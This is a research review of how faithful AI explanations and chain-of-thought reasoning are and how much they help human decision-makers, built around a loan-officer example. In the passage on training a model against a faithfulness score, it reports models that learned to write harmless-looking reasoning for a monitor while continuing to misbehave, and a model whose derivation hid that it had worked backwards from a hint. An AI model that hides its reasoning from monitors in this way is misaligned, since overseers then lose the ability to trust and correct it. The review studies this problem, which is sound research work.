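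A model's written reasoning seems to matter to its answer on some tasks but not on others. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links this difference to task difficulty, and tests the link by inserting errors into the reasoning to see whether the model follows them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, and that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. If so, reasoning about a hard mathematical proof may deserve more trust than reasoning about a loan decision, which a model could well make without writing anything down.

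For that kind of decision, a short explanation may also be more informative than the full reasoning. Mayne and colleagues compared the two for the Qwen 3 models and found that explanations written for the user gave higher scores, even though they averaged 135 words and the reasoning averaged 722.

Analyzing a model's internal activity could show whether an explanation is faithful in some cases where the text alone can't. Barez and colleagues describe a model that was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint. Detailed methods of this kind scale poorly to large models, however, and less demanding ones give only coarse or correlational evidence.

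### Using a score to produce better explanations

A developer can already use the NSG to choose between models or prompts. It is much less useful for deciding whether to show a particular explanation to a loan officer, because it is an average over many cases. For the same reason, it can't support Meske and colleagues' rule that systems should withhold explanations they can't verify.

A model's low confidence might be a rough warning that its explanation is less faithful. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations raised observers' accuracy by 12 points when the model's stated confidence was high and by less than 5 when it was low. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), which uses a different measure, also found that final answers were less faithful to the reasoning when the model was more uncertain. It found no consistent link between faithfulness and correctness, so an officer can't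 reliably infer from a correct answer that the reasoning behind it is faithful.

Developers can also train models on a score of this kind. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) added cues to questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. A second model read the first model's reasoning and predicted what the first model would answer without the cue. When the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning to acknowledge the cue's influence, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten versions that led to correct predictions. They also discouraged it from attributing its answer to a cue that had made no difference.

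For gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the score for detecting a cue's influence by 35 points, but it improved prediction on ordinary related questions by only 2 points. The smaller gain is probably the better guide to what a bank could expect, because the researchers had planted the cues and could tell the model which influence to report, while nobody at a bank knows in advance what is influencing a decision. The training also did not carry over to cues that argued against an answer instead of for one, which suggests that the model had learned a fairly specific behavior.

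Ordinary training may also make explanations more faithful. Agarwal and colleagues suspected that training on human feedback reduces faithfulness. But when Mayne and colleagues tested successive versions of one model family, Olmo 3, the NSG generally rose during the later stages of training, which include learning from preferences. This result comes from only one family, and explanations that make a model easier to predict aren't necessarily truer.

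Any score that developers train on may also become less trustworthy. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which models were rewarded partly for reasoning that looked acceptable to a monitor. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while they continued to misbehave. Rewarding correct predictions is safer than rewarding reasoning that looks good, but a model could still learn to write whatever helps the observer predict correctly, whether or not it is true. Sun proposes checking whether a model trained on one measure of faithfulness also improves on others. If it doesn't, the training has probably improved the score but not the explanations.

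## What user studies show about explanations and decisions

An explanation can score higher for faithfulness without helping loan officers make better decisions. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers have to give some people AI advice with the explanation and others the same advice without it, then compare how many correct decisions each group makes. Enough of these experiments now exist for meta-analyses, which pool many results into one estimate.

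### How much explanations add on average

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles and compared how many answers participants got right when choosing from fixed options. People who had AI advice with an explanation scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people who had no help (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76), but only 0.09 standard deviations higher than people who had AI advice alone (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16).

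A standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary. If people's accuracy typically varies by ten percentage points around the average, a gain of 0.09 standard deviations is about one point. If scores follow a bell curve and we pick one person at random from each group, the person with explanations would score higher 52 or 53 times in 100. Most of the benefit of explained advice therefore comes from the advice itself.

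Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, checking, for example, whether the researchers assigned people to groups at random and whether they dropped participants afterwards. The low-risk studies showed a gain of 0.05, which could easily be due to chance, while the four high-risk studies showed a gain of 0.28. Without those four, the overall estimate falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero.

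Haag also looked for differences between the main kinds of explanation.

| Kind of explanation | Gain over AI advice alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Similar examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The differences between these estimates are not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the three kinds of explanation are equally good. The intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide enough to include a modest benefit or a modest harm. Haag's conclusion that the kind of explanation doesn't systematically affect performance is therefore a little too strong.

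The table also doesn't show which properties matter, because properties can vary within each kind of explanation. A feature attribution, for example, may be faithful or unfaithful and may have three scores or three hundred. Haag wanted to examine other influences, including the validity of the explanations, but most studies either didn't report them or were too similar to compare.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, applied a stricter standard, complementary performance, which requires people with AI help to do better than either the person or the AI alone. They analysed 370 comparisons (effect sizes) from 106 experiments in 74 papers. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI's output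 came with an explanation made no significant difference to either result. They suggested that researchers focus less on explanations and more on how to divide the work between people and AI.

Whether people or the AI were better at the task did matter. When people were better, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. One study in the meta-analysis shows this contrast clearly because it used the same interface and AI accuracy for different tasks.

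| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust an AI's advice. If so, a loan officer who predicts repayment worse than the model will struggle to improve on its predictions, and an explanation will have to make up for the officer's weaker judgment before the two together can outperform the model alone.

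The same team has since repeated its analysis for generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a meta-analysis that updates automatically as new papers appear, with AI agents finding the papers, reading them and extracting the numbers. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. The averages were similar to the earlier ones. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35.

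This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). But the researchers call this analysis exploratory. They tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may differ from the others in ways that also affect performance. Haag's estimate is better evidence because it compares people with and without explanations in the same studies. Both results could be right if explanations from language models help more than the older kinds did, but *AutoAnalysis* can't show whether they do.

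### Whether people find out when they were wrong

A person may need practice to use an explanation well. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis to check what participants had been able to learn. In a typical study, people worked through 30 cases in one session with no practice and never found out which answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions where participants got this feedback.

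Feedback seemed to matter when people saw explanations. Without feedback, people who received explained advice did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (interval −0.48 to −0.11). With feedback, they did 0.30 better, although the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. When people saw no explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from experience how reliable the AI is.

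This is a plausible account of why the average effect is so small, but the evidence for it is limited. Only 24 effect sizes came from studies that combined explanations with feedback, and no experiment varied only the feedback. The studies that gave feedback may also have used easier tasks or more motivated participants. Berger and colleagues checked the characteristics recorded in the original meta-analysis and found that the effect went in the same direction each time, but they still call for experiments that test feedback directly.

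Loan officers get little of the feedback that these experiments provided. They must wait months or years to learn whether a borrower repaid, and Berger and colleagues warn that delayed or unreliable feedback hinders learning. A bank could instead train officers on old loans with known outcomes, although those would exclude everyone the bank had refused.

### Do convincing explanations hide errors?

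A small average effect could conceal two large effects that cancel out, if explanations make people more likely to accept both good and bad advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that could detect this.

In earlier studies, the AI had been much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people follow it more would have raised their scores. The researchers therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right 84% of the time on the reviews and 65% of the time on the LSAT questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people, and about 100 in each condition passed the checks and finished. For the reviews, they paid extra to anyone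 who scored above 90%, which nobody could do by copying the AI.

All participants who had AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation of that answer, and others saw explanations for the two most likely answers. The explanations were highlighted words or phrases in the review tasks and short written arguments in the LSAT task.

On average, people with AI help outperformed both the AI and people working alone in all three tasks, but explanations did not measurably improve their performance further. For beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the answer. Guo and colleagues later reanalyzed the data and also found almost no benefit from the explanations.

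The average hid opposite effects in two of the tasks, beer reviews and LSAT questions. In both, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The paper's abstract says that explanations increased acceptance of the AI's advice whether or not it was correct, but on book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues think this was because most of the AI's mistakes on book reviews were easy to spot, so participants learned to rely on it less.

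In the review tasks, participants also found out after every review whether they had been right. Those who saw explanations outperformed both the AI and people working alone, but those who saw only the AI's confidence did equally well. Explanations may therefore not be responsible for the good results that Berger and colleagues find in studies that combine them with feedback.

The experiment also provides some evidence about faithfulness. For the reviews, some participants saw words that the LIME method had identified as influential in the model. Others saw phrases that one of the researchers had chosen because they were convincing, without knowing what the model had used. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups. For the LSAT questions, all the explanations came from the researchers rather than the model. They condensed the published explanation of each correct answer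 and wrote arguments in the same style for the wrong answers. Participants therefore read an equally polished argument whether the AI was right or wrong, so it isn't surprising that the arguments didn't help them tell the difference.

As a remedy, Bansal and colleagues had the system also show the case for the second most likely answer when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended. But their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve, and people who doubted an answer couldn't always find the right one.

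### Explanations from language models

Palod and colleagues asked a similar question about language models. As described earlier, high school graduates judged answers to difficult exam problems, and half of the answers were wrong. The participants were in five groups of 25, and each person judged eight answers. The table shows how they did.

| What participants saw | Judgements that were correct | Accepted answers that were wrong ("false trust") | Wrong answers accepted |
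|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.8% | 47.3% | 53% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 58.3% | 43.9% | 58% |
| Answer and a summary of the model's reasoning | 56.2% | 43.6% | 52% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 60.4% | 41.9% | 55% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 60.4% | 40.9% | 47% |

The last column is calculated from two figures in the paper. Because half the answers were right, accuracy is the average of the share of right answers that people accepted and the share of wrong answers that they rejected. People who saw only the answer accepted 60.9% of the right answers and were accurate 53.8% of the time, so they rejected 2 × 53.8 − 60.9 = 46.7% of the wrong answers and accepted the other 53.3%. The rates that Palod and colleagues report directly differ from the calculated ones by at most about one percentage point.

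Palod and colleagues found that false trust was highest with the answer alone, which they acknowledge in a footnote and attribute to the participants' limited knowledge. This contradicts their claim that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone.

The false trust measure causes confusion because it can fall when people accept more right answers, even if they also accept more wrong ones. The one-sided argument lowered false trust by 3.4 points but raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted by about 5 points. That share is the relevant figure for judging whether explanations hide errors.

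They also claim that only the arguments for and against an answer genuinely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but people who saw the model's full reasoning were equally accurate. Those who saw the full reasoning accepted more answers, both right and wrong, than those who saw the arguments for and against. Arguments for and against are therefore the better choice when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it might with a dangerous medical treatment.

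With 25 people in each group, none of these comparisons is reliable. Each group made about 200 judgements. Even if these were all independent, the gap of 6.6 percentage points between the least and most accurate groups would have a 95% interval from about −3 to +16. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because judgements by the same person tend to be similar. Detecting a gap of this size four times out of five would have required roughly 110 people in each group.

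The results varied with what participants knew. Without an explanation, those who said they already knew the answer to a problem judged 80% of answers correctly, and those who said they couldn't solve it judged 47% correctly. The latter group judged 57% correctly with arguments for and against, and 59% with the model's full reasoning. These subgroups are even smaller, but the results fit the idea that explanations are most useful to people who can't work out the answer themselves.

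The evidence supports a limited claim that convincing explanations can hide errors. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several more studies in which explanations made people agree with AI outputs whether or not the outputs were right. It also cites attempts to correct this, such as making people think before they see the advice, which reduced overreliance without improving appropriate reliance. People who become more sceptical of everything will reject more advice, both right and wrong. Explanations most clearly reduced overreliance in the maze experiments described earlier, where they made every error visible.

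### When the advice is right and the explanation is wrong

An incorrect explanation can also do harm when the AI's advice is correct. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, studied 160 people who made decisions with AI support. When correct advice came with an incorrect explanation, people picked up flawed reasoning that still affected them after they stopped working with the AI. The researchers call this a misinformation effect.

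Most of the experiments in this section would miss such harm, because they count all correct decisions made while the AI is helping, including those where someone follows right advice for a wrong reason. The harm appears later, when that person faces a similar case alone or has to judge whether the next piece of advice makes sense. For example, a loan officer who repeatedly reads that short credit histories led to refusals may start to refuse people for that reason without being prompted.

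Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) found a related effect with logic puzzles. Misleading explanations influenced participants although the advice itself was accurate. The researchers call this an "XAI halo effect", in contrast to the more familiar "white box paradox", in which persuasive explanations accompany wrong advice.

These experiments support requiring explanations to be true, but not necessarily faithful. A misleading explanation of a logic puzzle is wrong about the puzzle. The bank's explanation might be true of the applicant, who does have a short credit history, and false only about what the model used. The experiments don't show whether that kind of falsehood teaches people bad habits, though it could if the officer comes to give credit history more weight than it deserves.

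False explanations can also be more persuasive than true ones. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a randomized trial in which language models explained their verdicts on pieces of information. Deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones, and could make people believe false information more strongly than they had without AI. A developer who chose the explanations that shifted people's opinions most might therefore choose deceptive ones.

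### Do easier measures predict decisions?

Experiments on decisions are expensive, so researchers often ask people to predict the AI's output instead, which is the usual test of simulatability, or ask them which explanations they trust and prefer. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared both methods with performance on a real decision.

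Participants saw photographs of 24 plates of food and had to say whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four plates that the AI had classed as similar or listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the other, 102 people made the decision themselves, 65 with explanations.

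| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at predicting the AI | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people making the decision | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's answers preferred explanations that showed similar plates, while those who made the decision themselves preferred lists of ingredients. But those making the decision caught far more of the AI's errors when they saw the similar plates. This difference did not show up in the prediction task, where people predicted the AI equally well with both kinds of explanation.

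Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is that people have to study an explanation to predict what the AI will do, but can skim it when deciding about food. A small follow-up study supports this. When 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, which forces them to pay attention, eight preferred the similar plates, as people in the prediction task had.

The mismatch is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Accuracy across all the decisions didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, and it hadn't in the prediction task either. The prediction task failed only to show which kind of explanation exposed errors, but that may be what a designer of decision support most needs to know.

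The experiment was also one of the more favourable ones for explanations. People who saw explanations with the AI's advice made 74% of decisions correctly, compared with 68% for people who saw only the advice and 46% for people with no AI. However, only 19 people saw the advice without explanations, and those who saw explanations still did no better than they would have by following the AI every time.

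Confidence is also easy to measure. Hong and Roth asked 28 people to predict how a language model would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700. Part of the increase in confidence may have come from seeing each question a second time, and the study had no comparison group that saw the questions twice without explanations.

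Some explanations even led participants to change correct predictions about the model to wrong ones. In one case, the model explained its answer by comparing mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant took this as a sign of how the model would judge police officers, and predicted wrongly. Hong and Roth call such explanations persuasive but not diagnostic.

Their results also cast doubt on another shortcut, replacing human participants with language models. People gained only two percentage points from the explanations, while the two language-model observers gained about 15 and 30. The people saw a smaller set of questions, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Mayne and colleagues' scores from language-model observers may therefore overstate how much a loan officer would learn.

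*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) also tests using models in place of people, this time on decisions. It gives models that can process images and text the tasks from earlier experiments with people, to see whether explanations rank in the same order by how much they help. In one of the two tasks on reliance, the models did so well without advice that explanations could help them little. This will happen more often as models improve, and models that need no help with a task can't be used to find out which explanations would help people with it.

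In one task from the experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the AI's explanations also made people more confident but no more accurate. Participants answered difficult questions in three stages. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation. They had learned that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and they would have done much better by always accepting its answer.

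Ratings of usefulness are no more reliable. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025), people judged whether information was false with the help of two explanations, one based on its content and the other on social information. People became more accurate when the two explanations agreed. When the explanations conflicted, people rated them as more useful than either one alone, but were no more accurate. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, people judged beer reviews with the help of an AI. 70% found the AI helpful when they saw explanations that researchers had written and adapted to its confidence, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. These explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

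The ratings that Palod and colleagues collected are the most relevant to faithfulness. Participants said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards, but for only 56.5% of the reasoning that the first model had produced. Even that reasoning may not be fully faithful, but the one-sided arguments contained no information about how the first model had worked, so participants were rating how well the explanations read.

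People accepted 87% of the model's answers when they found its full reasoning helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful, but their judgments were correct more often when they found it unhelpful (67% versus 56%). This may be partly because confused reasoning tends to accompany wrong answers, which people were right to reject. Still, a developer who kept only the reasoning that people rated as helpful would have discarded the cases that people judged most accurately.

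### How often researchers test with people at all

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 mentioned human testing or feedback in their title or abstract. The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested their method with people.

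The true share is probably much higher. To count, a paper had to contain a word such as "human" or "user" next to one such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "feedback". The list doesn't include "study", so an abstract that mentions only a "user study" wouldn't qualify. The abstract of Bansal and colleagues' paper, which describes "user studies" with over a thousand people, doesn't seem to match the search. Suh and colleagues admit that their criteria are imprecise but note that even a tenfold error would leave the figure at 7%. They also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which about one in five had evaluated explanations with users.

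Many of the existing tests use measures that predict decisions badly. Suh and colleagues found that many of the 128 papers only asked participants whether a method was explainable, or which of two explanations was more explainable when one was obviously worse. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts.

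## When properties conflict, and who sets the weights

Even if better user studies showed that loan officers decide best with explanations that are both faithful and robust, the bank's developers might be unable to provide them, because improving one property often makes another worse. Subhash and colleagues describe several such conflicts. A more faithful explanation of a complicated model usually has to be longer. Averaging the explanations of similar cases makes them more robust but can remove detail that was true of one case. Making explanations equally faithful for men and women can lower their average faithfulness. Developers therefore need to know which property to give up, and how much of it.

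### Turning priorities into numbers

In *Directly Optimizing Explanations for Desired Properties*, Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024) generate explanations from priorities that the developer states as numbers. They work with feature attributions and measure each property with a loss, which gets smaller as the property improves.

In the table, wₙ is the explanation of case n, and ∇f(xₙ) is the gradient (rate of change) of the model's output for that case. S is larger for pairs of cases that are more alike, and T is larger for pairs of inputs that are more closely related.

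| Property | Loss | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Σₙ ‖wₙ − ∇f(xₙ)‖² | Distance between each explanation and the model's gradient |
| Robustness | Σₙ,ₘ Sₙₘ ‖wₙ − wₘ‖² | Distance between the explanations of different cases |
| Smoothness | Σₙ Σᵢ,ⱼ Tᵢⱼ (wₙᵢ − wₙⱼ)² | Differences between the scores of related inputs, such as neighbouring pixels |
| Complexity | Σₙ ‖wₙ‖₁ | Total size of the scores, ignoring plus and minus signs |

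The developer multiplies each loss by a weight, written λ, and the method finds the explanations with the smallest weighted total.

Tadesse and colleagues point out that an explanation can be optimal on all four properties only if the model is linear, meaning its gradient is the same everywhere. If the gradient varies between cases, explanations that match it must vary too, which makes them less robust.

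Properties can conflict even when the model is linear. Suppose a model adds 2 points per unit of income and 5 per unit of savings. The scores 2 and 5 are perfectly faithful and robust, but they aren't perfectly smooth if income and savings count as related inputs. Their complexity loss isn't zero either, because that would require every score to be zero.

### A worked example

Take the model f(x) = x², which has one input, and explain its output at x = 1 and x = 2. The gradient of x² is 2x, so the perfectly faithful explanations are 2 and 4. Call the explanations we choose a and b. To balance faithfulness against robustness, we minimise

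(a − 2)² + (b − 4)² + λ(a − b)².

Setting the derivatives to zero gives a + b = 6 and b − a = 2 ÷ (1 + 2λ).

| λ | Explanation at x = 1 | Explanation at x = 2 | Faithfulness loss | Robustness loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 1.28 | 0.16 |
| Very large | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

(The sum that Tadesse and colleagues use counts each pair of cases twice, so a λ of 0.5 here corresponds to 0.25 in theirs.)

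As λ grows, the explanations become more alike and less faithful. With λ = 0.5, someone at x = 1 reads that the output rises by 2.5 per unit of x, when the true rate there is 2. With a very large λ, both explanations approach 3, and each is wrong by 1. The arithmetic doesn't determine which row is best. An auditor may want the first row, and someone with a "what if" question may want the last.

Some conflicts between robustness and faithfulness are avoidable. The gradients of real models are often noisier than the models' outputs. Subhash and colleagues cite a proof that, under some assumptions, averaging can improve both properties at once. Developers can also train the model itself to have a smoother gradient. But neither remedy helps with x², because its gradient has no noise and differs between the two points.

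### From weights to explanations

Robustness makes the general problem hard, because the best explanation of one case depends on the explanations of similar cases, which depend on others. When the developer knows all the cases in advance, Tadesse and colleagues use standard optimisation methods to solve for all the explanations together.

A bank receives applications one at a time, so its rule for producing explanations must also cover future applicants. Tadesse and colleagues treat the model's gradients at a sample of points as noisy measurements of an unknown function that gives the explanation for any input. They estimate that function with Gaussian process regression, a statistical method for inferring a whole curve from a limited number of measurements. The weights determine how similar the method makes the explanations for neighbouring inputs. They prove that the result approaches the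 best weighted compromise as the sample grows, though this version of the method doesn't handle complexity.

LIME and SmoothGrad involve the same choice, but developers who use them don't have to state it. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over random points near the case, and LIME fits a simple model to the AI's outputs at such points. The developer sets how widely to sample, and a wider sample is supposed to give steadier explanations with less local detail. The width therefore works like a weight on robustness, although it looks like a technical setting and many users will leave it at the default.

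The sampling width is also an unreliable control. For example, the function f(x) = x³ has gradient 3x². If SmoothGrad samples from a normal distribution centered on x with standard deviation δ, the average gradient is 3x² + 3δ². The true gradients at x = 1 and x = 2 are 3 and 12. With δ = 1, SmoothGrad gives 6 and 15. These are still 9 apart, so the explanations are no more robust by this measure, and each is now wrong by 3. Tadesse and colleagues also found in experiments that wider sampling of a cubic function made SmoothGrad less faithful but no more robust.

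Their other test functions included waves and exponentials. For some of these, changing the width of SmoothGrad or LIME could make both faithfulness and robustness worse. They also tested two methods designed to handle several properties. One blends explanations from existing methods, so those explanations limit its results. The other searches for explanations that can't be improved on one property without a loss on another, but the developer can't control which of these it returns. For most functions, only the direct method covered the full range of best compromises.

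They also applied it to ResNet-50, an image classifier. There, SmoothGrad could trade faithfulness for robustness but did not improve smoothness, while the direct method could adjust all three. People might call either a lack of robustness or a lack of smoothness "noise" in a heatmap, so a developer who promises to remove noise has to specify which kind.

The direct method's advantage is partly built in, because it minimises the same losses the researchers used to score it. They didn't test the explanations on users. Their results show that developers can get the balance they specify, at least for fairly simple functions, but not that the balance improves decisions.

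### The person who chooses λ

Tadesse and colleagues hope their approach will give end users more control over explanations. But someone still has to choose the ranking of properties that it applies. At a bank, a developer or manager would probably choose the weights, and the choice could affect what the loan officer learns.

Suppose the model's output changes by 3 for each unit of credit history and by 0.4 for each unit of a postcode score. The developer minimises the faithfulness loss plus λ times the complexity loss. This moves each feature's score in the explanation towards zero by λ ÷ 2, and any score smaller than that becomes exactly zero. With λ = 1, credit history gets a score of 2.5 and the postcode gets 0. The officer sees a short explanation that omits the postcode, and the bank can truthfully say it is the best explanation for the chosen weights. Publishing λ would at least warn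 the officer that small influences may be missing.

Weights are also hard to interpret because their effect can depend on the inputs' units. If savings add 2 points per thousand pounds, a λ of 1 reduces their score in the explanation to 1.5. If the bank records savings in hundreds of pounds, the same model adds 0.2 points per hundred, and the same λ removes savings from the explanation. Developers can prevent this by putting all the inputs on a common scale, but they then have to choose the scale.

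A limit may be easier to discuss than a weight. Subhash and colleagues recommend making explanations as robust as possible while keeping them above a required level of faithfulness. In the x² example, a developer could cap the faithfulness loss at 0.5 and then make the two explanations as similar as possible, which again gives 2.5 and 3.5. Such a limit fits Jacovi and Goldberg's idea of an explanation that is faithful enough for its use, but someone still has to justify the choice of 0.5.

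The US credit rules described earlier settle part of the question for notices to refused applicants, but not for the explanations a loan officer sees before deciding.

### One name, many formulas

People who agree on the weights may still disagree about what they are weighting, because the same property can have several formulas. According to Nofshin and colleagues, the survey by Subhash and colleagues contains more than 100 formulas, including the 20-odd for robustness mentioned earlier.

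Two formulas for faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Tadesse and colleagues mostly use gradient matching, the loss in the table above. They also consider function matching, which compares the model's output with the sum of each input times its score. For x² at x = 1, the gradient is 2 and the output is 1, so gradient matching ranks a score of 2 above a score of 1, and function matching does the reverse.

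| Explanation | Error under gradient matching | Error under function matching |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (2 − 2)² = 0 | (2 × 1 − 1)² = 1 |
| 1 | (1 − 2)² = 1 | (1 × 1 − 1)² = 0 |

Both explanations are true of the model in some sense. The first gives the effect of a small change in x, and the second accounts for the size of the output. Which one counts as faithful depends on the reader's question.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two deletion tests described earlier, can also give conflicting results. Suppose a model estimates the risk of default from an applicant's credit history, savings and postcode, and gives low savings heavy weight only in certain postcodes.

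| Information the model receives | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| All three facts | 80% |
| Savings and postcode, without credit history | 70% |
| Savings and credit history, without postcode | 50% |
| Credit history only | 50% |
| Postcode only | 20% |

One explanation cites the credit history and another cites the postcode. Deleting the postcode lowers the estimate by 30 points and deleting the credit history lowers it by only 10, so the postcode explanation is better on comprehensiveness. But the credit history alone comes within 30 points of the full estimate, while the postcode alone misses it by 60, so the credit-history explanation is better on sufficiency. A bank that keeps "the most faithful explanation" could show its officers either one, depending on which measure it uses. Subhash and colleagues say that what the tester puts in place of a deleted fact also has a significant effect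 on the results.

Formulas for complexity have similar problems. One counts the inputs with nonzero scores. Another, from Bhatt and colleagues, converts the scores into shares of the total and calculates their entropy, which is low when a few inputs dominate. An explanation with three equal scores has an entropy of 1.10. An explanation with twenty scores, where one accounts for 90% of the total and the others share the rest equally, has an entropy of 0.62. The second explanation is simpler by this formula, though the officer has twenty numbers to read instead of three.

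Some formulas for robustness measure the largest change in an explanation among similar cases, and others measure the average change. A method that is steady for almost everyone but erratic for a few applicants will score badly by the largest change and well by the average. The bank might reasonably care about the average, while an applicant who gets one of the erratic explanations would care about the largest change.

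### What does a training reward favour?

These formulas were mostly written for explanations that give each input a score. Explanations in sentences are harder to optimise directly, so developers influence them through training, where a reward replaces the weighted sum. A property left out of the reward may still improve by luck, but it can also get worse without lowering the reward. Rewards based on human approval tend to favour plausibility, for the reasons given earlier. Researchers have recently tried to reward other properties.

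Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, rewarded language models for mentioning a factor if and only if it had changed their answer. In one example, a model is told that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and answers that Jordan did so to be helpful. The researchers then insert the word "secretly". If the model's new answer is that Jordan wanted to take credit, its explanation should mention the secrecy, but if the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave it out. The researchers used equal numbers of influential and uninfluential insertions so that a model couldn't do well by always or never mentioning them.

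The paper measures success by the correlation between whether an inserted word or hint changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. For random words, the correlation rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. For hints, such as a claim that a teacher favours one answer, the reported correlation was as high as 0.66. However, the paper gives identical figures for hints under a different kind of training, so the results for random words are safer to rely on.

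That other training taught the models to say yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. They became much better at this but still usually didn't mention the insertion in their explanations, so being able to detect an influence evidently doesn't make a model disclose it.

Explanations became shorter after training, especially when they didn't mention the insertion, and Cheah and colleagues warn that this may remove context that people need for oversight. The skill carried over to new datasets but barely to new kinds of influence. Only Llama showed any transfer from random words to hints, with a correlation of 0.18, and neither model showed transfer from hints to random words. The researchers labelled insertions as influential or not by testing the models before training, so some of the improvement may come from the models' answers moving towards those labels. They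 didn't measure whether the models got worse at the tasks, or whether people found the new explanations plausible.

The reward is also narrow, covering only the inserted word or hint, so the rest of an explanation could be false without the model losing any reward. It penalises leaving out a real influence as much as citing a false one. An auditor looking for discrimination would probably penalise omissions more heavily, while a busy officer might be more annoyed by false alarms. The equal penalties therefore reflect a judgement about which mistakes matter, and to whom.

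Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used training examples instead of a reward. They found the word whose removal most reduced the model's confidence in its answer, then trained the model to name that word, delete it or replace it when asked for an explanation. They counted an explanation as faithful if making the edit it implied changed the model's answer.

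Faithfulness rose in 15 of 18 comparisons and fell in three, across two models, three tasks and three styles of explanation. Task accuracy didn't change significantly. But even after training, only one of the 18 comparisons had more than half of its explanations pass the test. The training examples often failed too. In a check on messages expressing positive or negative feelings, only 30% to 44% of the examples passed, since removing or replacing one word often isn't enough to change an answer. Doi and colleagues used models based on Llama 2, which is now old, and newer models might learn more from the same training.

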